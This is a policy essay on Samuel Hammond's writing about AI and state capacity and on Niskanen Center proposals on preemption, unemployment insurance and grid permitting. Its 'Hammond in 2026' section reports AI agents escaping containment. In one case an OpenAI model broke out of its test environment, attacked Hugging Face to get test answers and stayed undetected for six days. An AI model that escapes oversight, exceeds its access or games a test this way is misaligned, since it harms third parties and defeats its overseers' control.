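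*Faster Growth, Fairer Growth* (Lindsey and Hammond 2020) expanded the argument into a general economic program. Brink Lindsey, then a vice president at Niskanen, had also come from Cato. In the Niskanen Center's *A Plan for Faster, Fairer Economic Growth*, he and Hammond discussed their "shared drift away from libertarianism", and their colleague Will Wilkinson described the report as the big policy picture the center had been trying to develop. In November 2021, while Hammond was still there, the Niskanen Center published a paper on state capacity, blaming both conservative hostility to government and progressive attachment to procedure. One of the paper's five priorities was how federal agencies buy and use information technology.

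In the AI essays, Hammond keeps the idea that technology can change faster than institutions and turn people against them, along with his belief that liberty depends on a capable state. But he says little about social insurance. The 2018 paper proposed linking working-age benefits to past employment and contributions. In the essays, he expects income to shift from labor to capital and tax revenue to fall, which would leave fewer people with the work record to qualify and less money for benefits.

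### How cheap information could weaken a government

In Part I of "AI and Leviathan," Hammond imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could accept the loss of privacy, protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls, or have the government control the glasses. They could not just agree not to use the glasses, because each person would gain by using them whatever the others did.

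In Hammond's view, AI is the real version of the glasses because it extracts information that was always present but too hard to read. It can identify people by their walk, work out what they are typing from the sound of the keys, or locate bodies in a room from disturbances in the Wi-Fi signal. He also cites a system that detects lies from a picture of a face with more than 93 percent accuracy. But if one traveler in a thousand were dangerous and the system were right about 93 percent of both dangerous and innocent travelers, it would flag about 75 innocent people for each dangerous one it caught. Institutions may still use such a system, which could be intrusive even if it is unreliable.

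Hammond thinks a few people who misuse AI could change the rules for everyone else, as 19 hijackers did for air travel in 2001. He wants defensive uses of AI to advance quickly and does not want to pause development, but he worries that releasing every powerful model openly could help attackers before it helps defenders.

Part II connects easier access to information to the size of government. The economist Ronald Coase used transaction costs to explain why companies exist. These are the costs of finding someone to deal with, bargaining, and checking that they keep their word. When they are high, a company does the work itself instead of hiring a contractor. Hammond thinks governments grew for similar reasons. For example, a city could not expect passengers to investigate every taxi driver, so it licensed the drivers.

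If AI makes checking easier, private systems can take over some of this work, but easier monitoring can also make governments bigger. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the spread of railroads and telegraphs helped the federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 because politicians could monitor distant officials. He expects liberal governments to lose ground this time because constitutional rights limit what they may monitor and because companies adopt AI sooner. The first reason is weaker than it looks because agencies can buy information that companies collect, and already buy location data from brokers.

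Part III of *AI and Leviathan* describes what Hammond expects if American government barely changes. He calls the result "techno-feudalist" because people would get security and other public goods from private organizations whose rules they accept on entry, much as they accept searches at an airport. Uber is his small-scale example. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to 10 percent in five years, and private platforms with driver ratings took over much of what a public commission had done. But the city still regulated the business, and in 2018 it capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and required minimum pay for drivers.

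Hammond forecasts that by the 2040s countries will have become police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, or open societies with AI-assisted governments like Estonia's. America would count as a failed state except for scattered cities and districts that govern themselves well. He offers the forecast as informed speculation for planning, and left the better path, in which government changes along with AI, for a planned Part IV.

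### A court with more cases than it can hear

In "AI and Leviathan," Samuel Hammond expects AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts in the early 2030s. Suppose a court receives about 10,000 civil cases a year and can decide that many. Some people with a good claim for $1,500 never sue, because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. AI that drafts the papers for $20 would remove that obstacle, for bad claims as well as good ones. If filings doubled and the court got no more judges, it would fall behind by 10,000 cases a year. After three years, a new case would have three years' worth of cases ahead of it.

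Hammond expects such a court to sort its cases by type and push many into private arbitration, where an AI judge could read all the evidence and rule in an afternoon. He also expects some regulators to suffer the equivalent of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so many requests that it can't respond to anyone. Agencies must respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule, so thousands of distinct, well-argued comments could delay the rule for years. Hammond returned to the idea of such attacks in an interview with Forethought, an AI research group.

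But legislatures and courts have more ways to respond than Hammond's forecast suggests. Legislatures can raise filing fees, judges can penalize frivolous suits, and courts can use AI to sort incoming cases. Some of the new cases would also be ones that people should have been able to bring all along. Arbitration can be overwhelmed too. In 2021 Amazon stopped requiring customers to arbitrate after lawyers filed about 75,000 demands, each of which could cost the company fees. Arbitration also depends on the courts to enforce an award when the loser refuses to pay.

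Hammond would probably answer that these remedies require a government that can act quickly. He describes American reforms getting stuck in judicial review, the Senate filibuster, purchasing rules and union protests. These obstacles are a serious problem for a court that wants new software, but raising a filing fee is much easier.

### The English Civil War as evidence

Hammond assumes that AI will be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which he connects to the English Civil War of the 1640s. Cheap printing let religious dissenters find one another and organize against the Church of England while Parliament challenged the king. The press was then about two centuries old, but Hammond says the war came just as printed output began to grow very fast. He sees similar conditions in the United States, which has bitter cultural divisions and disputes over censorship.

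The mechanism is plausible, but the timing supports it less than Hammond suggests. He says that legal controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643. They collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the king's court of Star Chamber, and Parliament restored licensing in 1643. The crisis was already under way by 1641. Charles I had ruled for eleven years without Parliament and had to recall it in 1640 to raise money to fight the Scots. Printing helped people take sides in that conflict, but it is hard to say whether there would have been a war without it. The Dutch Republic also had a large and fairly free press, yet it avoided a civil war of this kind in those years.

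The comparison with printing also fits poorly with Hammond's prediction in Part III that AI will break states up. On his account, printing eventually helped build strong nation-states, and those states made individual rights possible. He may be right that AI changes costs in a different way, but then we can't learn much from the history of printing about where AI will lead.

### The narrow corridor

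*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) restates the thesis in the language of political science and public administration. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or beats 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. It borrows the "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while a strong state and a strong society balance each other. A state that becomes too powerful is a "despotic Leviathan", and one that becomes too weak to protect anyone is an "absent" Leviathan.

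AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, and the authors consider three parts of government where this might happen:

- **Decisions inside agencies.** AI agents could do work that now takes an official's judgment. The Internal Revenue Service audits many low-income families partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. Better AI could handle the complicated returns of the rich. But an agency can't punish an AI system for a bad decision, and one faulty model could repeat its mistake across many agencies.
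- **The structure of agencies.** A single system could replace layers of offices, or AI agents could fill the existing posts. The first arrangement could leave control with very few people.
- **Democratic input.** A "digital twin", an AI model of a citizen's views, could comment or even vote on that person's behalf. The authors ask whether such models would be accurate and whether people would lose something valuable by not taking part.

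"AI and Leviathan" is also good on enforcement. In 2022 Tesla recalled its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty intersections. Police usually overlook this. Software makes every violation visible, so a law that officials used to enforce with discretion becomes much stricter even though its text hasn't changed.

The authors recommend technology that protects privacy, research into how AI models reach their decisions, and agencies that combine AI with human judgment. They would update competition law and the rules for private use of AI, create ways for large numbers of citizens to deliberate and give feedback, and keep AI officials answerable to elected ones. They also want governments to plan for several possible futures and test new arrangements on a small scale.

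These proposals are sensible but very general. Pahlka and Greenway named statutes to amend and offices to fund, whereas Bullock and his co-authors rarely say who should act or what they should do first. The link to Hammond's Niskanen years is clearer in their historical account. They cite his 2018 paper when describing the growth of the modern welfare state, and argue that democracies survived industrialization partly by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. They do not propose an equivalent for workers displaced by AGI.

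Bullock and colleagues also acknowledge that governments and companies may adopt AI slowly. In one field study, a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process. Slow adoption is a stronger objection to Hammond's dates than to his thesis, which depends on the gap between government and everyone else. Agencies will have time to adjust if companies and litigants are as slow as the tax department, but his argument becomes stronger if only the agencies are slow.

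### Hammond in 2026

Hammond forecast that AI agents would escape between 2024 and 2027, and by 2026 some had. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Hammond wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation in August 2026, describes an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to its test. Its agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had also reported AI systems breaking containment.

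Hammond was less successful in predicting how well people would control the most powerful models. In 2023 he forecast that control would become easier as models grew, and that by about 2030 the largest would be "eminently controllable". He now compares the state of the field to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom and cannot make it stop. He had also warned in the essays that AI might first wear down the institutions needed to deal with superintelligence. Serious failures of control came instead while those institutions were still in place, which makes their competence more urgent than his original sequence implied.

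Hammond's recent work is mostly about advanced AI models and competition over them, including export controls and the possibility that AI will automate AI research. He still thinks about government, though, and in the Forethought interview he discussed Estonia's digital government as a model and the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in an age of plenty. A listener objected that the Emirates are probably backing a force accused of mass killing in Sudan's civil war. The choice is also odd because Part III grouped Gulf-style monarchies with police states, and such monarchies lie well outside the narrow corridor.

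### Whether AI makes state capacity reform obsolete

In *How to Build State Capacity*, a panel recorded in San Francisco in September 2024, Santi Ruiz asked Hammond and Pahlka whether AI would make the debate about state capacity obsolete. Their written work suggests that neither would give a simple yes. Part III of "AI and Leviathan" blames old technology and accumulated procedure for the government's failure to respond to AI, and much of that passage is close to Pahlka's own arguments.

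Pahlka and Hammond differ on how much of the present government is worth saving. Pahlka wants to make existing agencies competent. In *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era* (2026), an episode of The AI Policy Podcast, she says policy itself still needs reform and that AI could help officials simplify complex regulations. StationLM's summary of the episode quotes her as saying that government is entering the AI era "having not solved the last problems". Hammond also wants agencies to use AI, but thinks government must make "painful concessions" and give up functions that AI makes unnecessary. He suggests that self-driving cars could leave the federal road safety agency with little purpose, and that private sensors and satellites could replace much of the National Weather Service.

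Hammond's case is strongest for agencies that mainly collect information or check quality, because private systems may do those jobs more cheaply. It is much weaker for food aid or unemployment benefits. A private company can process the claims, but it cannot levy the taxes that pay for them, and somebody with public authority still has to decide who qualifies. For programs like these, Pahlka's reforms remain as necessary as they were before AI. Hammond's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, seems to agree. Its *Competent Bureaucracy* (July 2026) argues that laws become mere statements of intent when agencies can't carry them out.

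## Federal AI law, job loss and power for data centers

Pahlka and Hammond write about how government should use AI and whether it can adapt in time. Much of the debate in Congress has been about who may regulate the companies that build AI. The Niskanen Center has no known position on that question, but it has detailed proposals on unemployment insurance and the power grid. AI has made both more important, though the center's analysts often wrote the proposals with other problems in mind.

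### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 House Republicans added a ban on state AI laws to H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the ban would have stopped states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This would have been preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

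The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But every provision in such a budget bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so senators tied the ban to new money for broadband. Supporters also renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and exempted laws that apply generally, according to LawAI, a legal research group. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

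Senators were less united than that count suggests. Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee failed. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the critics. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the ban because they wanted consistent national rules, but the clause would have removed most state laws written for AI without creating any national rules to replace them.

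Republican leaders considered trying again that November through the annual defense bill, and Trump promoted the idea (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Some conservatives objected that Washington was overreaching. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025) predicted that a separate preemption bill would fall short of 60 votes in the Senate. Congress passed the defense bill without the ban, and in December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in November 2026 New York was still preparing to enforce its law on the largest AI developers starting in January.

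Niskanen is not known to have made a statement for or against preemption. Its annual report does not discuss AI law, and it came out in June 2026, three months before AI companies signed voluntary commitments in a White House accord, so it does not cover that agreement either. The last federal AI bill Niskanen is known to have endorsed is the AI in Government Act, in 2018.

Niskanen's connections are weak evidence of its position. Adam Thierer, who co-wrote "Soft Law for Hard Problems" while at Mercatus, was an early advocate of a moratorium and now works at R Street, whose president advises Niskanen. But neither outside co-authors nor advisers set the center's policy. Niskanen's general outlook doesn't settle the matter either, since its liking for open markets might favor a single national rulebook, while its interest in capable government might favor keeping the state laws until Congress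 can write a competent replacement.

### A displaced worker's claim

The center has published a good deal on job loss, mainly about unemployment insurance, which replaces part of the wages of people who lose a job through no fault of their own, for up to 26 weeks in most states. Each state runs its own program. Employers pay for it through payroll taxes, and in normal times state taxes cover the benefits while federal taxes cover administration, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive summary* of its reform plan. Applicants must have earned enough in the recent past and left the job for an acceptable reason.

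These rules exclude most self-employed people, most people who quit, and anyone looking for a first job. A freelance translator whose clients switch to an AI model would usually get nothing, and so would a graduate who can't find work because companies have stopped hiring beginners. The Regulatory Review's *Post-Pandemic Reforms to Unemployment Insurance* describes a proposal from outside Niskanen to extend coverage to gig and self-employed workers.

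The Niskanen Center's *A UI System That Works* (2023) argued for higher, longer-lasting unemployment benefits that replace a more uniform share of wages across states. It also called for less paperwork and more help finding work, on the grounds that requiring people to search for jobs is not enough.

State agencies would need money to carry this out. Will Raderman, an employment policy analyst at the center, told a House committee that the basic federal allocation for running the programs had fallen by about $900 million, or 27 percent, after inflation since 2007 (Raderman 2024). Congress releases more only when the workload exceeds expectations, which makes it hard for an agency to hire staff or replace software before a recession. A law that diverts money from the account for administration contributes to the problem. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *Three key moments from hearing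 on unemployment insurance reforms* (2024), Raderman calls changing that law "our view at the Niskanen Center", so the recommendation is the center's as well as Raderman's.

The center's most specific proposal is the separation certificate, a form that employers would fill in whenever a worker leaves. *Separation anxiety* (Raderman and McCabe, 2025) takes the idea from Canada, which has required a similar record since 1973. Joshua McCabe, who co-wrote the paper, directs social policy at Niskanen. American unemployment insurance programs made $6 billion in improper payments in 2024, or 15.9 percent of all their payments, counting those that went to ineligible people and those that were too high or too low. Canada's rate is usually about 5 percent.

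Suppose a bookkeeper earned $1,000 a week until her employer gave the work to an AI system, and her state replaces half of lost wages. Under the present system, she applies and says the company laid her off. The agency can check her earnings against wage records, but it has to ask the employer why she left. If the employer is slow to answer, the agency may have to start paying her $500 a week before it knows the reason. If the employer then says it dismissed her for misconduct, and the agency agrees after eight weeks of payments, the state may want back the $4,000 she has received.

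Under the proposed system, the employer sends her and the agency a certificate when she leaves. If the employer confirms the layoff in it, the agency can approve the claim without further inquiry. If the employer alleges misconduct, she learns of the allegation at once and can contest it before the payments accumulate. Her benefit is still $500 a week and still runs out at the same time. If she had been a freelancer, she would have had no employer to issue a certificate and probably no benefit.

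The proposal's weakness is that the certificate would put the employer's version of events on file first, and employers pay higher taxes when more of their former workers claim benefits. The Economic Policy Institute argues that this tax rule turns employers into adversaries of workers who apply. Workers would therefore need an easy way to dispute the certificate. But employers already give their version under the present system, and a worker is better off seeing it in the first week than in the eighth.

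The savings would also be smaller than the comparison with Canada suggests. The Niskanen Center's *How states can help curb UI overpayments and improve efficiency* attributes one-fifth of improper payments to missing or late information about why a worker left. If the certificate eliminated all of those, the American rate would fall from 15.9 to about 12.7 percent, less than a third of the way to Canada's. The certificate might also stop some identity thieves, who would not have one to show, but that effect is harder to estimate. The Canadian form has 22 categories of information. Niskanen would leave most of them out, since errors in past wages cause only 6 percent of improper payments. It considers seven states especially well placed to adopt the form, including Colorado, Michigan and New Jersey.

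Raderman and McCabe wanted to reduce errors and fraud after the pandemic, during which the programs paid out $888 billion, an estimated $191 billion of it improperly. They were not writing about AI, but the certificate would still help if AI caused a wave of layoffs, because agencies would have fewer employers to follow up with while claims piled up. However, people who can't find another job in their field need longer benefits or a new occupation more than a faster decision, so the 2023 plan matters more for them.

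### Automation research and other kinds of help

James Bessen, an economist and senior fellow at Niskanen, has studied automation in research published elsewhere. His best-known example is the cash machine. Banks needed about a third fewer tellers in each city branch after they installed the machines, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers held up for years. Automating part of a job can therefore increase demand for the people who do the rest. But teller jobs fell sharply once customers began banking by phone.

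Automation can reduce individual workers' incomes even when total employment doesn't fall. Bessen and three co-authors followed workers at Dutch firms that automated and found that over five years they lost, on average, about a tenth of one year's earnings. Public benefits made up only part of the loss, even though the Dutch system is much more generous than America's. Karen Dynan, a Harvard economist on Niskanen's board, co-wrote a paper on fiscal policy in July 2026. Neither that paper nor Bessen's research commits the center to a position.

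Wage insurance deals with the kind of loss Bessen measured by paying part of the difference when someone takes a new job at lower pay. The federal program for workers displaced by trade, which stopped admitting new groups of workers in 2022, offered it to people aged 50 and over. It covered half the gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. If the bookkeeper were old enough and took a job at $700 a week, she would get $150 a week and reach the limit after about 67 weeks. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that workers eligible for this program went back to work sooner. But wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, so it would be least useful if AI reduced the number of jobs overall.

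A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI could pay more and include retraining without raising the cost of every other claim, but it would be hard to prove that AI caused a layoff. The bookkeeper's employer might have bought the AI system because sales were falling, or might cite AI to avoid admitting that they were. The trade program had the same problem, because the Labor Department had to investigate whether imports had contributed to a layoff before workers could get help. Unemployment insurance doesn't depend on whether a machine, an import or a recession was responsible, so it is a better first line of defense, even though it leaves many people out.

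### How soon new power could reach a data center

Niskanen warns in its annual report that rising demand, much of it from AI data centers, and more erratic weather are straining the grid. Some of the center's proposals would relieve the strain much sooner than others.

Kenneth Sercy, who manages Niskanen's work on energy abundance, concentrates on power plants that developers are ready to build. Before a new plant can connect, the grid operator studies its effect on the rest of the system. The median wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023, according to the Works in Progress article *Why American data centers can't plug in*. In *More power, faster*, Sercy (2026) wants Congress to have federal energy regulators speed up these studies, partly by automating them and favoring projects that are ready to go. Sercy also wants Congress to shorten environmental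 reviews and encourage utilities to put better wires on existing lines, which lets them carry more power with little construction.

Sercy expects these changes to add tens of gigawatts of new supply a year through 2030, though the article doesn't show how he reached that figure. The changes are Niskanen's most useful proposals for a data center that needs power this decade. But a data center also needs its own grid connection, which faster studies for power plants don't provide. New wires may help more directly if the local line lacks capacity.

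Some developers avoid the wait by building a power plant next to the data center. Rachel Levine, Niskanen's senior transmission analyst, accepts that this can get a data center running sooner. But a site with no grid connection is expensive and risky to operate, so most developers still want a connection eventually. Some accept limited access in the meantime, such as grid power only at off-peak hours. Levine therefore concludes in *Bypassing the grid won't save us from having to build more* (2026) that on-site plants will not much reduce the need for new long-distance transmission lines.

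Niskanen prefers high-voltage direct current (HVDC) for those lines. Most of the grid uses alternating current. Direct current loses less energy over long distances, and operators can control where it flows, but each end of the line needs an expensive converter station. *Unlocking HVDC* (Allen and Levine, 2025) proposes a national network of HVDC lines, built gradually and with little or no taxpayer money. A region in a heat wave or cold snap could then import power from one with milder weather. Much of the paper's argument concerns blackouts and military bases, which depend largely on the civilian grid.

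One obstacle is money. Levine and Olson (2026) write in *HVDC transmission can improve reliability and affordability* that electricity markets don't value HVDC lines' ability to steady the grid's voltage and help restart it after a blackout. Time is a bigger obstacle for anyone building a data center now. The Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) puts the average wait for a transmission permit at six and a half years, so a developer who applied today could not start construction until the middle of 2033. Sercy also thinks that large numbers of lines between regions are unrealistic before the 2030s. The lines could make power cheaper and more reliable for a data center that is already running, but they will arrive too late to help it open.

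Niskanen has not supported every quick source of power. It backed Michigan's legal challenge when the Energy Department used emergency authority to keep a coal plant in the state open past its planned retirement.

### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress has now adopted several of the center's ideas on transmission. On September 30, 2026, the Niskanen Center (2026) announced that it "strongly supports" the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, known as BAAJA. The statement quotes Liza Reed, its director of climate and energy policy, and picks out three changes:

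- Federal regulators can already approve some power lines when states fail to, but only in corridors that the Energy Department has designated. The act removes the need for a designation.
- Neighboring regions must plan lines between them together and decide in advance who pays.
- Federal rules may not give the local utility first claim on building a line that a regional or interregional plan has selected, so other companies can compete.

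The first change removes a step in approving a transmission line, and the second deals with disputes over cost that can stop a line before anyone applies for a permit. The third, competition, may lower the price, but running the bidding could add time. None of the three will bring power to a data center quickly, and Niskanen's statement doesn't mention data centers. Changes to environmental review elsewhere in the act could help sooner, by speeding up power plants that need federal approval. State and local governments approve or reject many other plants, as Sercy points out.

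The Senate passed the bill on November 19. The House approved it 249 to 176, according to Focal News' *House Sends Sweeping Environmental Permitting Overhaul to Trump's Desk* (2026), and Trump signed it on December 3. Niskanen may have had some influence on the result. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, says the Senate's version contained more than 95 percent of the recommendations in its own permitting plan, and two of its members credit Niskanen's research with helping them. However, their praise appears in the center's own annual report, which would be unlikely to include less favorable comments.

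The act divided people who want more clean energy. Unions and the clean energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *What's up with the new federal permitting reform bill?*, welcomed its "blockbuster transmission reforms" but thought it left the National Environmental Policy Act toothless. Roberts also reported that lawyers feared fossil fuel projects would get "forever permits" that later administrations could not withdraw. Lowman (2026), in *Will a Proposed Law Let Trump Handcuff His Successors to Fossil Fuels?*, was less worried, arguing that market conditions will determine how many of those projects companies build.

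After Democrats won the midterm elections in November, some opponents wanted to wait for a better bill. Common Dreams' *Ezra Klein Is Dead Wrong on Permitting Reform* (2026) urged Congress to kill the current bill and return to the subject once Trump had left office. Supporters replied that a better bill might never come. In *On Anti-BAAJA Bullshit*, Trembath (2026) quotes Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democratic negotiators, who warned that there was "no guarantee" of another compromise that could pass the Senate. The supporters' argument was stronger. Trump could have vetoed a more Democratic bill until January 2029, and waiting until then would have added two years to power lines that already take a decade to complete. Alec Stapp, who wrote on technology for Niskanen in 2018, also campaigned for the act, but for his current employer, the Institute for Progress.

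Another criticism is about who gains from all this building. Permitting reform is central to the abundance agenda, a movement to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. Niskanen takes some credit for starting the movement and employs an abundance coordinator. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* argues that the movement's ties to AI industry figures may attract money but will hurt it politically. The article cites rural Michigan, where opponents of a planned $7 billion data center fear higher electricity rates and a threat to their water supply.

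The charge about money doesn't obviously apply to Niskanen, which has no known donor specifically for AI work. The worry about electricity rates is harder to dismiss, because a utility that builds lines and plants for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers. Levine answers that long-distance lines keep prices down for everyone by bringing in power from wherever it is cheap. That may be true in the 2030s, but households could be paying for the construction well before then. The act has a more direct remedy, a rule that Roberts describes as making data centers pay more than their share of grid costs, but it is not among the provisions Niskanen singled out for praise.
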